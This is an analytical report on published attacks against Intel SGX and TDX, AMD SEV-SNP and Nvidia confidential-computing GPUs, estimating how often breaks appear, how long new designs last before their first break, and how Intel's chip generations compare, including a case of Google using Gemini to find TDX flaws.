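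After 2023, SGX had 1.4 entries a year, TDX had 2.4 and SEV-SNP had 5.5. The SGX and TDX rates fall inside the earlier interval of 1.0 to 3.5, and only SEV-SNP is clearly above it. All four recent SGX entries are physical attacks, and the table has no new software attack on SGX after Downfall in 2023. This may be because Intel fixed the worst problems, or because researchers lost interest in a product that Intel is withdrawing.

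The rate of new SEV-SNP breaks has probably risen since 2023, but the evidence that breaks in general are appearing faster is weak. The totals for the last three years are 4, 7 and 10. If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this steep in either direction would still appear about one time in nine. Four of the ten entries for 2026 are the attacks on AMD's Infinity Fabric (Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior), and counting them as one design mistake changes the totals to 4, 7 and 7.

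The record has worsened more clearly in severity. Ten of the 21 recent entries are attacks that forge attestation, about 3.4 a year (interval 1.6 to 6.3). Until October 2025, the table's only forgery of SEV-SNP attestation, BadRAM, needed physical access. In the next 14 months, researchers demonstrated five that did not. Foreshadow had already made software forgery possible on SGX in 2018, but anyone who planned around SEV-SNP in early 2025 assuming forgery required physical access had to revise the plan within a year.

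*Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) analysed the 109 security bulletins the Qubes project issued between 2011 and August 2025. Qubes OS is a desktop operating system, not a TEE, but it runs each group of tasks in its own virtual machine and depends on the processor to keep those machines apart. Its bulletins therefore cover many of the same hardware flaws, and they give some idea of what to expect next. The yearly number of bulletins jumped around the start of 2015 and has been flat since 2018.

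De Gregorio also tried to forecast each year's count from the years before it. Curves designed to model how people discover vulnerabilities did no better than the average of the previous three years, which was off by about 2.7 bulletins on average. The test compared only ten forecasts, so it could not have detected a small advantage. Still, the result is a reason to prefer a recent average to an extrapolated curve. For the three TEEs together, that average is about seven bulletins a year.

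### Why breaks come in families

The Qubes bulletins also show how a new idea can change the count. Of the 109 bulletins, 23 concern transient execution or microcode. None of the 36 from before 2018 is in this group, but nearly a third of the 73 since then are. Transient-execution attacks recover data from traces left by work that the processor started and then discarded. Processors had been vulnerable to them for years, but researchers published the first two, Spectre and Meltdown, only in January 2018, and others then knew what to look for. De Gregorio attributes the change to waves of outside research, not to any decline in the quality of Qubes.

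SGX had a similar wave of attacks. Five of its 12 attacks (MDS, CacheOut, Crosstalk, MMIO Stale Data and Downfall) recover data left in the processor's internal buffers and registers. They appeared over four years, as one team after another found a new buffer or a new way to get data into one. Van Schaik and colleagues observed that processors unaffected by one of these attacks usually needed similar fixes when the next one appeared.

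Incomplete fixes also lead to follow-up attacks. On 8 October 2024, according to Intel's *TDXDown* (2024), researchers at the University of Lübeck published a way around a TDX feature meant to stop a host from running a protected machine one instruction at a time. Intel changed the feature in the next version of its TDX software. Ten months later, *TDXploit* defeated the new version and stepped through the protected machine with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than the paper reports with no countermeasure at all.

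After BadRAM, AMD and Intel added a start-up check for memory that can be reached at two addresses. That check also lasted about ten months, until Battering RAM got past it by creating the duplicate addresses after start-up. AMD's fixes for the July 2025 flaws that Skyfall builds on lasted 16 months. A first break of a new kind is therefore reason to expect another within a year or so, even after the vendor has fixed the first.

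Publication schedules bunch the dates further, so two entries in one month are weak evidence of how much was discovered that month. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and about Staleus the same month. XCA published BreakFAST on 12 May 2026, after an embargo of seven and a half months, while the Staleus paper was due at a conference in August. AMD asked for MilanLaunchy, an unrelated attack by researchers in Beijing, to be published on the same day in May as BreakFAST.

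All this makes the Poisson intervals too narrow. One way to correct them is to suppose that families of related attacks arrive independently, and that each brings all its members with it. The 21 recent entries fall into roughly 12 families. Five entries interfere with the memory modules or the connection to them (BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop), and four attack the Infinity Fabric. Heckler and WeSee, which both inject false interrupts or exceptions, form a pair, as do TDXdown and TDXploit. The other eight stand alone. The variance of the total is then about the sum of the squared family sizes, which gives a standard deviation of

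$$\sqrt{5^2 + 4^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 8 \times 1^2} = \sqrt{57} \approx 7.5$$

For 21 independent attacks it would be $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6. The interval for the recent rate widens from 4.4–11 to roughly 2–12 a year. This probably overcorrects a little, since members of a family can appear years apart, and someone else might sort the attacks differently. But the wider interval better shows how far the next few years could differ from the last three.

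### Flaws and the people looking for them

The number of new breaks found each year, like a clean record, depends on both how many flaws exist and how hard people look for them. Separating these two causes requires other evidence, some of which is available.

A flaw can be years old when it is published. StackWarp lets a malicious host corrupt a protected machine's execution, and CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) lists every AMD generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. The earliest of those chips went on sale in 2017, so the flaw went unpublished for more than eight years. It counts as a 2026 break only because that is when a team exploring undocumented processor settings found it.

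MilanLaunchy has a similar history. AMD disclosed the underlying flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how its authors searched old bulletins for a usable flaw, reverse-engineered the firmware and built the first working exploit. They reported it to AMD in January 2026. They then combined it with BadFuse, a newly found weakness in how the chip protects its fused secrets.

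New features do add flaws, however. Version 1.5 of Intel's TDX software grew by almost 35,000 lines of code and introduced live migration, which moves a running protected machine to another server. The worst of the five flaws Google found is in this feature and cannot affect a machine whose owner has disabled it.

A good part of AMD's apparent disadvantage may come from one university's choice of target. Researchers at ETH Zurich took part in 10 of the 21 entries since 2024, and all 10 affect SEV-SNP, which has 16 entries in total. Without ETH Zurich's work, seven SEV-SNP entries would remain, because one of the 10 covers Relocate-Vote, which a team at the University of Toronto found. That is 2.4 a year, the same rate as for TDX. Other groups might eventually have found some of the same flaws, however.

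Google's first review of TDX took nine months, examined 81 potential attack vectors and confirmed ten security issues, according to Security Affairs' *Google researchers found multiple security issues in Intel TDX*. Microsoft's researchers then worked with Intel for four months on version 1.5 and examined 29 attack vectors, ending with two weeks on site, according to Intel. Both expert teams had access to the source code, but when Google reviewed version 1.5 in the middle of 2025, it still found five vulnerabilities in the production release.

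These reviews also distort comparisons between vendors. Reviewers invited in early may find flaws that never reach customers or become public breaks. A vendor that invites no reviewers may look better until outsiders get hold of the hardware.

Attack equipment has become cheaper and easier to copy. Earlier devices for spying on DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, were bulky and had to slow the memory down. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) built one for $159 in parts that works with the memory at full speed, and released the circuit designs and firmware. Software tools spread in the same way. For example, *Skyfall* artificially paused its test machine when a key was exposed, but pointed out that a real attacker could do this with SEV-Step, an existing technique for running a protected machine step by step.

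Bug bounties may also have played a part. Intel opened its programme to all researchers in early 2018, and AMD launched a public one in 2024. A run of new attacks came soon after each, but the first run also followed the publication of Spectre, and the second followed wider use of SEV-SNP. The counts are too small to isolate the effect of the bounties.

### What AI has found so far

Google's second TDX review is the best-documented case of an AI system finding flaws in a TEE. The team used Google's language model, Gemini, to look for spots in the TDX software that are vulnerable to a Spectre attack. There, the code checks that a number is within bounds, but the processor guesses the result and briefly reads memory beyond the limit. Programmers can prevent this with an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check to finish, but they have to find each vulnerable spot first.

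Swidowski and colleagues split the software into 97 entry points because the code and documentation would not fit into the model all at once. For each entry point, they gave Gemini the relevant code and specifications and a description of what would make it exploitable. A slower, more capable version of Gemini looked for candidate vulnerabilities, and a faster version summarised the results. The full run took about five hours.

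It produced around 200 reports, most of them useless. Almost half were duplicates. In others, the model had misunderstood which memory was secret, or had flagged loops that would be very hard to exploit. After three days of sorting, the team had 16 plausible cases:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real, but Intel had already fixed it | 9 |
| New, and Intel acknowledged a security impact | 5 |
| Exploitable only on processors that behave differently | 2 |

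The five new cases led to three CVE numbers. Each scored 4.1 out of 10 for severity, against 7.9 for the migration flaw, so the flaws Gemini found were real but among the least severe in the review. The team had less to report from its search for memory and logic errors. Gemini's bug reports there were convincing, and experts needed a long time to check each one. The team reduced this work by having separate Gemini sessions check the reports, because a session that had claimed a bug tended not to retract it.

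People had already caught nine of the 14 real flaws that Gemini flagged, or 64%. If those 14 were a fair sample of all such flaws in the software, people had missed about a third. The sample is tiny, and Gemini probably detects the same obvious patterns that people do, in which case the missed share would be larger.

The review used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since far surpassed. The code was slightly too large for the model's context window, and Gemini could not test suspected flaws on a running system. The team built a toolkit for running such tests on real TDX hardware, but most of the Gemini work was done before it was ready. Someone repeating the review with current models could connect them to the toolkit, and would probably find more flaws with less sorting by hand.

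AI models will probably cause a temporary surge in published breaks, concentrated in firmware and other code they can read. Old code is getting a much closer inspection than it ever had, and once vendors run the same tools before release, fewer flaws should reach customers. Attacks that require soldering on a device or spending weeks measuring undocumented circuits should speed up less. Governments can run the same searches in secret, so their rate of discovery could rise while the public count stays flat.

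## How long a new product lasts before its first public break

The five TEE designs that Intel and AMD have launched (SGX, SEV, SEV-ES, SEV-SNP and TDX) lasted a median of two years before someone published an attack that reads secrets or forges attestation. The shortest lasted less than a year and the longest three years. Later chips with SGX lasted about one year, mainly because they inherited flaws that researchers were already studying. The yearly count of breaks doesn't show these times because it mixes old and new products.

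### When the clock starts and stops

The measured time to a product's first public break can depend heavily on the chosen start and end points. For TDX, the start could be its announcement in 2021, its launch or its general availability, and the end could be the first attack of any kind or the first serious one.

| First attack that counts | From announcement, by year | From launch, 10 January 2023 | From general availability, 14 December 2023 |
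|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler, April 2024: alters execution | 3 years | 15 months | 4 months |
| TDXdown, 8 October 2024: access patterns | 3 years | 21 months | 10 months |
| TEE.fail, 28 October 2025: forges attestation, with physical access | 4 years | 34 months | 22 months |
| Google's second review, 10 February 2026: full takeover by software | 5 years | 37 months | 26 months |

TDX lasted four months or five years, depending on the definition. The last row uses the date of Intel's (2026) security advisory, which came out with the fixes.

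General availability is the best starting date for measuring how quickly outside researchers work. The launch date is safer for an inspector, because a hostile owner with a cloud provider's early access could have spent the 11 months between launch and general availability looking for flaws. The announcement date matters mostly for attacks that need only a design document. The figures below count from the launch year unless another date is given.

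It can also be unclear how to grade a break. TDXdown counts as an access-pattern attack because it reveals which instructions a protected machine runs, not the data itself. But Wilke, one of its researchers, reports using it to recover cryptographic keys from the widely used software libraries wolfSSL and OpenSSL. A customer who lost a key that way would reasonably say that TDX failed in October 2024, a year before TEE.fail.

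### Eight families of SGX chips

The survey by van Schaik and colleagues lists the release year of each of eight Intel processor families and the publication year of each attack. The intervals below are the publication year minus the release year, excluding the two attacks outside Intel's threat model.

| Family | Release year | First attacks | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake | 2015 | Foreshadow, 2018 | 3 |
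| Kaby Lake | 2016 | Foreshadow, 2018 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake | 2017 | Foreshadow, 2018 | 1 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh | 2018 | MDS, Plundervolt and SA-00219, 2019 | 1 |
| Whiskey Lake | 2019 | MDS, Plundervolt and SA-00219, 2019 | 0 |
| Comet Lake | 2020 | Crosstalk and PLATYPUS, 2020 | 0 |
| Ice Lake | 2021 (disputed) | MMIO Stale Data and ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | 1 |
| Rocket Lake | 2021 | MMIO Stale Data and ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | 1 |

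The survey's 2021 release date for Ice Lake is probably wrong for the chip it names, the Core i7-1065G7, a laptop processor that went on sale in 2019. The survey also lists a microcode fix for Plundervolt on Ice Lake in the last quarter of 2019, before the chip's supposed release. The 2021 date does fit the Ice Lake server processors, which Intel launched in April of that year. Ice Lake therefore lasted less than a year in laptops and about a year in servers before its first public break.

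Without Ice Lake, the other seven average 1.1 years, with a median of one year. Counting in whole years is imprecise. SGX chips first went on sale in late October 2015, so Skylake's three years could be anything from 2.2 to 3.2, and an interval recorded as zero could be almost 12 months.

The first three intervals all end with the same event, the publication of Foreshadow in 2018. Because that flaw affected three yearly releases, the newest release's interval is automatically two years shorter than the oldest's, so the falling numbers don't show that Intel's chips were getting worse. The three rows are a single observation of how long researchers took to find Foreshadow.

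The first attack on every later family in the table also affected an older family. Rocket Lake, for example, shares ÆPIC Leak with Ice Lake and MMIO Stale Data with every earlier family. Comet Lake is an extreme case because researchers published Plundervolt before the desktop chip named in the survey went on sale. The survey dates Comet Lake's Plundervolt fix to the quarter before the family's release year.

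A new chip can therefore be broken through flaws introduced with it or flaws carried over from older chips. Researchers start looking for the new flaws when the chip is released, but by then they have already had years to find the older ones. Skylake, the first family with SGX, is the only one in the table whose interval was not shortened by earlier SGX research.

### AMD's designs, TDX and Nvidia's GPUs

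AMD's first SEV processors went on sale in 2017. Hetzelt and Buhren published an analysis of the design's weaknesses that year, and in 2018 the SEVered attack extracted a protected virtual machine's memory in readable form. SEV-ES followed in 2019. In 2020, the SEVurity attack injected code into virtual machines protected by SEV-ES, and in 2021 CipherLeaks recovered private keys from them.

SEV-SNP launched in 2021 and was publicly broken the same year, whether or not physical attacks count. The CipherLeaks attack relied on the hypervisor being able to watch a protected machine's encrypted data change, which SEV-SNP also allowed. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, another 2021 attack, researchers in Berlin disturbed the voltage of AMD's Secure Processor on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips, which let them fake attestation reports. This attack required physical access.

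The next SEV-SNP generation, Zen 4, launched in 2022 and still let the hypervisor see the encrypted data, a weakness that was already public. AMD closed this channel with ciphertext hiding (Asad et al.), an option that arrived with Zen 5 in 2024. In October 2025, about a year after Zen 5's launch, TEE.fail extracted keys from SEV-SNP machines that had ciphertext hiding (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack read the encrypted data directly from the memory bus.

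Nvidia's Hopper, the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, shipped in 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reported the first weaknesses listed here. The researchers found that Hopper encrypts the contents of commands passing between the processor and the GPU but leaves most of their metadata exposed. A malicious host could use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity and possibly to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers didn't recover a customer's data or forge a GPU report.

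TEE.fail defeated a system using Nvidia's confidential computing by attacking the processor rather than the GPU. The researchers used stolen processor attestation keys to run AI workloads that appeared to have TEE protection but had none. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs need a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so someone who breaks the processor can often get around the GPU's protection too. Whether Hopper counts as broken in 2025 depends on whether the product is the GPU alone or the whole system.

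It is unclear when customers could first use confidential computing on Blackwell, Hopper's successor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found no cloud provider offering a Blackwell GPU with the feature switched on as of September 2025. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had measured the GPU's speed in that mode. Customers had therefore been able to use it for between four and 15 months by early December 2026.

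| Design | Launch | First weakness | First attack that reads secrets or forges attestation | Years to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 2015 | Page-fault tracking, 2015 | Foreshadow, 2018 | 0 and 3 |
| SEV | 2017 | Design analysis, 2017 | SEVered, 2018 | 0 and 1 |
| SEV-ES | 2019 | SEVurity, 2020 | CipherLeaks, 2021 | 1 and 2 |
| SEV-SNP | 2021 | CipherLeaks, 2021 | CipherLeaks, 2021 | 0 and 0 |
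| TDX | 2023 | Heckler, 2024 | TEE.fail, 2025 | 1 and 2 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2023 | Exposed metadata, 2025 | None on the GPU itself | 2 and at least 3 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2025 or 2026, by cloud access | None | None on the GPU itself | At most about 1 so far |

In 2015, Xu and colleagues published the SGX weakness, a method for tracking which pages of memory an enclave uses. Every design with a known weakness had its first within two years of launch. If SEV-ES is dated from 2017, when AMD's setup guide first listed it, its intervals grow to three and four years.

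### Flaws found before release

Some flaws don't affect the time to a product's first public break because reviewers find them before customers get the product. The best-documented case is Google's first review of TDX, which Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*. The team confirmed ten security issues and prompted five further changes to harden the design. Intel fixed all ten issues before the final release, according to Google's security research group, Project Zero (2023).

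The worst of the ten would have been a complete break. One of Intel's signed start-up modules handled interrupts incorrectly when it handed control back to ordinary software, so untrusted code could run with the module's privileges and compromise any protected machine. The team also pointed out that, by design, all modules of this type run with the same privileges, so a bug in one can endanger the others.

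The ten issues have no CVE numbers because they existed only in pre-release code, so a list built from CVE numbers would omit them. They don't count as breaks here because no customer was relying on TDX yet. Counting them would give TDX a negative time to first break. They do suggest that the first public break of TDX would have come much sooner without the review.

The review still left important parts unexamined. Google could not see the source code for MCHECK, the component that checks the machine's configuration. It also had no TDX hardware to test and did not examine physical attacks. Intel later published the source code that Google had reviewed, which made it easier for outsiders to look for flaws.

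The second expert review, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024), is harder to classify. It describes six vulnerabilities in TDX 1.5 and makes 15 recommendations for hardening it. One vulnerability let a malicious host alter a virtual machine's recorded identity while migrating it. The hardware would then sign an attestation report for the wrong software. This was possible even if the owner had not marked the machine as movable.

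Intel says the review took place before the release of TDX 1.5. But these flaws received CVE numbers, and Intel fixed the attestation flaw in version 1.5.05, a later version than the one that fixed two of the others. Some customers may have run the vulnerable software in between. If so, the first forgery of TDX attestation became public no later than August 2024, eight months after general availability, and TDX's interval before its first public break falls from two years to one.

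A pre-release review can delay the first public break without removing all the serious flaws. Swidowski and colleagues later found five such flaws in the production version.

### Products that nobody has broken yet

Hopper and Blackwell have not yet had a public break, so statisticians would call them censored observations. Hopper, for example, has lasted at least three years, but its full time to first break is unknown. Leaving the two out of the average understates how long products last, because it drops the ones that have survived. Treating today's date as the date of their first break also understates it.

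The Kaplan–Meier method uses such products for as long as there is information about them. At each age when a break occurred, it divides the number of products broken at that age, $d_i$, by the number still unbroken and under observation just before, $n_i$. The estimated share of products that last beyond age $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

The table applies this to the seven designs, measuring the time until the first attack that reads secrets or forges attestation. Blackwell counts as one year old and unbroken, which is generous.

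| Age in years | Still under observation | Broken at this age | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 (SEV-SNP) | 6/7 = 86% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 (SEV) | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 (SEV-ES, TDX) | 71% × 2/4 = 36% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 (SGX) | 36% × 1/2 = 18% |

Six designs reach age one. SEV is broken at that age, and Blackwell drops out of the count because it is only one year old, which leaves four designs at age two. The median is two years, when the estimated share of designs still unbroken falls below half. Leaving out both GPUs would not change the median but would lower the share lasting more than two years from 36% to 20%.

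Other reasonable choices change the result by about as much:

- If TEE.fail counts as a break of Hopper, the share lasting more than two years falls to 18%.
- If only software attacks count, TDX lasts until Google's second review in 2026. The share lasting more than two years rises to 54%, and the median becomes three years.

Seven products are too few for a precise estimate. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 20 percentage points for the two-year estimate, so the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 75%. Even that interval is too narrow, because CipherLeaks counts as the first public break of both SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and the method treats the two breaks as independent.

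Kaplan–Meier also assumes that the censored products are otherwise similar to the rest, which is probably not true of the GPUs. Nvidia publishes few specifications and keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of Hopper's design from patents, driver code and experiments. Researchers who have to do this first will take longer to break a product, even if it has as many flaws as the others.

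### How old the flaws are

Time to first break measures how long a product went without a publicly known break, not how long it was secure. The relevant figure for security is a flaw's age at publication, counted from the release of the first product that contained it.

Nine of the ten attacks in the SGX survey that fall within Intel's threat model affect Skylake. Those nine flaws were thus three to eight years old when disclosed, with Foreshadow the youngest and Downfall the oldest. The tenth, ÆPIC Leak, was about three years old if Ice Lake dates from 2019. The median age of all ten was 4.5 years, whereas a typical SGX family lasted one year before its first break.

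The two figures differ because one old flaw can be the first public break for several new chips at once. Other old flaws can also remain undisclosed after a chip's first break. Skylake already had the Downfall flaw when researchers published Foreshadow, but Downfall stayed unpublished for another five years.

These ages are probably underestimates. SGX was eight years old in 2023, so no flaw in the survey could be older than that, and the survey leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which get older every year. Flaws in other hardware can go unpublished for at least as long, as StackWarp did on AMD chips for more than eight years.

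The longer a flaw exists before it is revealed, the more past evidence an inspector has to doubt. If researchers show in a chip's fifth year that its owner could always have forged attestation reports, a fix protects only later reports. The inspector could not tell from the earlier ones whether the owner had already found the flaw.

### The honeymoon effect in software

There is much more evidence on software. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) covers 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers. It counts only vulnerabilities with a practical, demonstrated exploit, which is close to the definition of a break used here. The median release lasted 110 days before its first such vulnerability.

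Clark and colleagues found that in 62% of cases, the first vulnerability in a software release took longer to appear than the second did after the first. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. They called this quiet early period the honeymoon effect. Standard models of software bugs predict the opposite, that people find the easiest bugs soon after release and discoveries then slow down.

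The proposed explanation is that attackers need time to learn a new system, which at first matters more than the quality of its code. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability also affected an earlier version, where it had gone unnoticed. When the first vulnerability was new to the release, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high as when it was inherited. Some releases shipped with vulnerabilities that were already public, as Comet Lake and Zen 4 did. Including those cut the median honeymoon to 83 days.

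Old code also remained a source of vulnerabilities for years. Clark and colleagues traced 61% of the vulnerabilities in Windows Vista to earlier versions of Windows. They also cite Ozment and Schechter, who found that 62% of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system came from the original code. Half of those took more than two and a half years to be discovered.

TEEs show a similar pattern on a longer timescale. SGX went three years before its first serious break and another year before the next ones, a ratio of about three. TDX went 15 months from launch before Heckler and another six before TDXdown, a ratio of 2.5. If the count starts at general availability, the ratio is only about 0.7, so TDX had no honeymoon. Two products are too few to establish the effect for hardware, particularly when the choice of starting date can reverse the result.

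The finding about reused code probably applies better to TEEs, because new TEEs reuse important parts of old ones. TDX uses an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports, and Nvidia's GPUs rely on TDX or SEV-SNP to protect the machine that controls them. An attacker of the newest product can therefore start with a component that researchers have been attacking for years.

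## How Intel's generations compare

New Intel chips have usually been immune to most attacks published before the chips went on sale, and vulnerable to most of those published afterwards. More attacks are therefore known to work on older chips, but this is weak evidence that newer ones are better built. TDX closed several of the routes that attackers had used against SGX, but it relies on a large new piece of Intel software that has had serious flaws.

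### Why newer chips have shorter lists

*SGX.Fail* covers ten attacks within Intel's threat model and lists the processor families each affects. Nine affect Skylake, the first family with SGX, and only three affect Rocket Lake, the last family in the survey.

| Family | Release year | Attacks that affect it | Attacks per year to 2023 | Of these, published 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake | 2015 | 9 | 1.1 | 2 |
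| Kaby Lake | 2016 | 9 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake | 2017 | 9 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh | 2018 | 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Whiskey Lake | 2019 | 8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Comet Lake | 2020 | 5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Ice Lake | 2021 (disputed) | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Rocket Lake | 2021 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The improvement disappears when attacks are counted per year. By 2023, Skylake had been out for eight years and had averaged 1.1 attacks a year, while Rocket Lake had been out for two years and had averaged 1.5. But a Poisson model gives 95% intervals of 0.5 to 2.1 attacks a year for Skylake and 0.3 to 4.4 for Rocket Lake, so Rocket Lake could be much better than Skylake or much worse. The rates also depend on the release year used. Ice Lake's falls by half, to about 1.3, if it is counted from 2019 instead of 2021.

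The last column compares the families more fairly because it covers the same three years for each. Researchers published three in-scope attacks in that period: MMIO Stale Data, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall. All three affect Ice Lake and Rocket Lake, while only two affect each of the six older families.

Rocket Lake is the clearest example of the general pattern. Intel had fixed the earlier flaws, so none of the seven attacks published between 2018 and 2020 affects Rocket Lake, but all three later attacks do. Van Schaik and colleagues used a vulnerable Rocket Lake server to extract the secret seed of the Secret Network, so even a processor with few known flaws can be seriously broken.

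Newer chips have one practical advantage in that a flaw Intel has removed from the silicon needs no patch. Older chips depend on their owners installing microcode updates, which Intel eventually stops supplying. The survey gives no repair date for Downfall on Skylake and lists the chip only as end-of-life.

These families have not diverged since the survey. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the repairs that SGX and TDX processors needed between February 2024 and February 2026. Whiskey Lake, Comet Lake and Rocket Lake all needed the same single repair, for a flaw in how the processor predicts which instructions to run next.

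### The shared parts that leaked

Seven of the ten attacks recover data from a part of the processor that an enclave shares with other software. The main shared parts are the caches, which hold recently used data close to the processor's cores, and the buffers that data passes through on its way to and from them.

| Attack | Shared part | What leaked | Families affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Cache nearest the core | Any enclave data in the cache | Skylake to Coffee Lake |
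| Data sampling, or MDS (2019) | Buffers inside the core | Data on its way in or out | Skylake to Whiskey Lake |
| CacheOut (2020) | Cache and the same buffers | Stored enclave data | Skylake to Whiskey Lake |
| Crosstalk (2020) | A buffer that serves all cores | Keys and random numbers | Skylake to Comet Lake |
| MMIO Stale Data (2022) | Buffers on the path to devices | Keys and random numbers | All eight |
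| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | A queue between levels of cache | Three-quarters of every second 64-byte block | Ice Lake and Rocket Lake |
| Downfall (2023) | Wide registers for bulk calculation | Data in use, including encryption keys | All eight |

Foreshadow was so damaging because the operating system could choose which enclave data to steal. SGX lets the operating system free up protected memory by moving an enclave's pages out and later back in. Moving a page brings its data into the cache even when the enclave is not running, so the enclave's own code could not prevent the theft. The attack could also obtain register contents, because the processor saves them to memory whenever something interrupts the enclave. Coffee Lake Refresh was the first family without the flaw.

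The data-sampling attacks of 2019 were less convenient for attackers because they caught only data passing through the processor's internal buffers. Coffee Lake Refresh and Whiskey Lake were immune to most of them but still vulnerable to two variants. CacheOut then showed how to push stored data out of the cache and into those buffers, which gave attackers back roughly the ability they had lost when Intel fixed Foreshadow. Comet Lake blocked both methods.

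Crosstalk still worked on Comet Lake. It reads a buffer that all cores share, so the attacker can run on a different core from the victim. Intel's fix lets only one core use the buffer at a time and clears it after each use.

ÆPIC Leak and Downfall show two ways a newer chip can be vulnerable. ÆPIC Leak affects only the two newest families in the survey, which suggests that a design change introduced it. Ordinary read instructions returned the leftover data, so the attack did not depend on work that the processor started and discarded. Downfall had been present since Skylake and remained through every redesign. It put keys at risk because it exposes the registers that Intel's encryption instructions use.

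Van Schaik and colleagues argue that Intel could have prevented much of this by clearing or dividing up shared parts from the start, as an academic design called Sanctum does. Intel instead fixed each part after someone showed that it leaked. Clearing everything at every switch between programs would have slowed the processors, which may explain Intel's choice.

### What TDX removed and what it kept

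Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX after its Diamond Rapids server chips, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware). TDX therefore matters more than SGX for anyone planning new hardware, and its designers could learn from several years of attacks on SGX.

TDX's clearest improvement over SGX is that the host has less control over memory. In SGX, the operating system manages an enclave's page tables, which record where each page of memory is. In TDX, the host can change those records only through the TDX module, a program that Intel signs and the processor protects. The memory controller also returns a fixed pattern if the host tries to read a protected machine's memory, so the host cannot watch the encrypted data change as it could on several generations of AMD's SEV.

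TDX also came with a defence against single-stepping, in which a host interrupts a protected program after every instruction and observes it in between. SGX had no such defence until Intel added one years after launch, and developers have to opt in to it.

A virtual machine protected by TDX still shares caches and other hardware with the host, which also decides when the machine runs. In *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, Kisand and Randmets (2025) judge that most attack routes against SGX applications remain relevant to TDX. They also consider TDX applications harder to audit. An SGX developer using Intel's standard tools declares every permitted call into and out of the enclave in one file. A TDX machine usually contains a full Linux system and many third-party programs, and no single file lists everything it can exchange with the outside world.

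The redesign also did not protect against devices attached to the memory bus. The TEE.fail attack, which uses such a device, affects 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 chips, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

### Countermeasures that researchers got around

TDX defends against single-stepping in two stages. It looks for signs that a host is interrupting a protected machine suspiciously often, then switches to a prevention mode that lets the machine run an unpredictable number of instructions between interruptions. TDXdown (Wilke et al., 2024) describes a weakness in each stage. A host could avoid detection, so that the prevention mode never started, and could work out how many instructions the machine had run even when the mode was on.

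Intel fixed the first finding in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module and rated its severity 2.5 out of 10. It ruled that the second, StumbleStepping, was outside the purpose of the defence and did not assign it a CVE number. Intel also pointed out that the cryptographic libraries in the demonstration had weaknesses that an attacker might exploit even without TDX.

The updated defence lasted ten months. *TDXploit* describes how a host could use a protected machine of its own to learn the defence's internal state, then predict and manipulate what the defence would do to the victim. With these techniques, the researchers recovered an encryption key from 8,986 observed encryptions and the secret behind one-time login codes from a single observation. They call the underlying flaw fundamental, and an ordinary adjustment like the one in version 1.5.06 is unlikely to fix it.

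Intel's later defence for SGX, AEX-Notify, was also broken. After each interruption, it prepares everything the enclave's next instruction needs, so that it finishes too quickly for the host to isolate it. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) found that a host doesn't need to isolate single instructions. Counting interruptions statistically was enough to steal a signing key from an enclave with the defence switched on.

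AEX-NStep relies on Hyper-Threading, a feature that lets two programs share one core. Dutly and colleagues conclude that AEX-Notify is unsuitable for machines that use Hyper-Threading. A verifier could probably avoid the attack by rejecting such machines, which is also standard advice for several older SGX flaws. The yearly count of SGX breaks excludes AEX-NStep because the count covers only attacks that enclave developers cannot prevent themselves.

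TDX's protection of the page tables was also incomplete. TDX still lets the host block and unblock pages, which it needs to do when moving a machine to another server, for example. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used this function to track which pages a protected machine touched, and found three new ways to observe the machine's use of the cache. They ran their experiments on Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, three successive generations of TDX chips.

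One target was a language model running inside TDX. Before a model processes a user's prompt, the software splits the text into short pieces and looks each one up in memory, so the text determines which parts of memory are read. By watching a single run, the host could reconstruct prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Google's Gemma 3.

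Intel announced no patch for this attack. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes it as observation that the architecture permits, and advises developers to write software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues built a version of the text-splitting step that hides its memory accesses with an acceptable slowdown, but they say that removing the cache side channels completely would require hardware changes.

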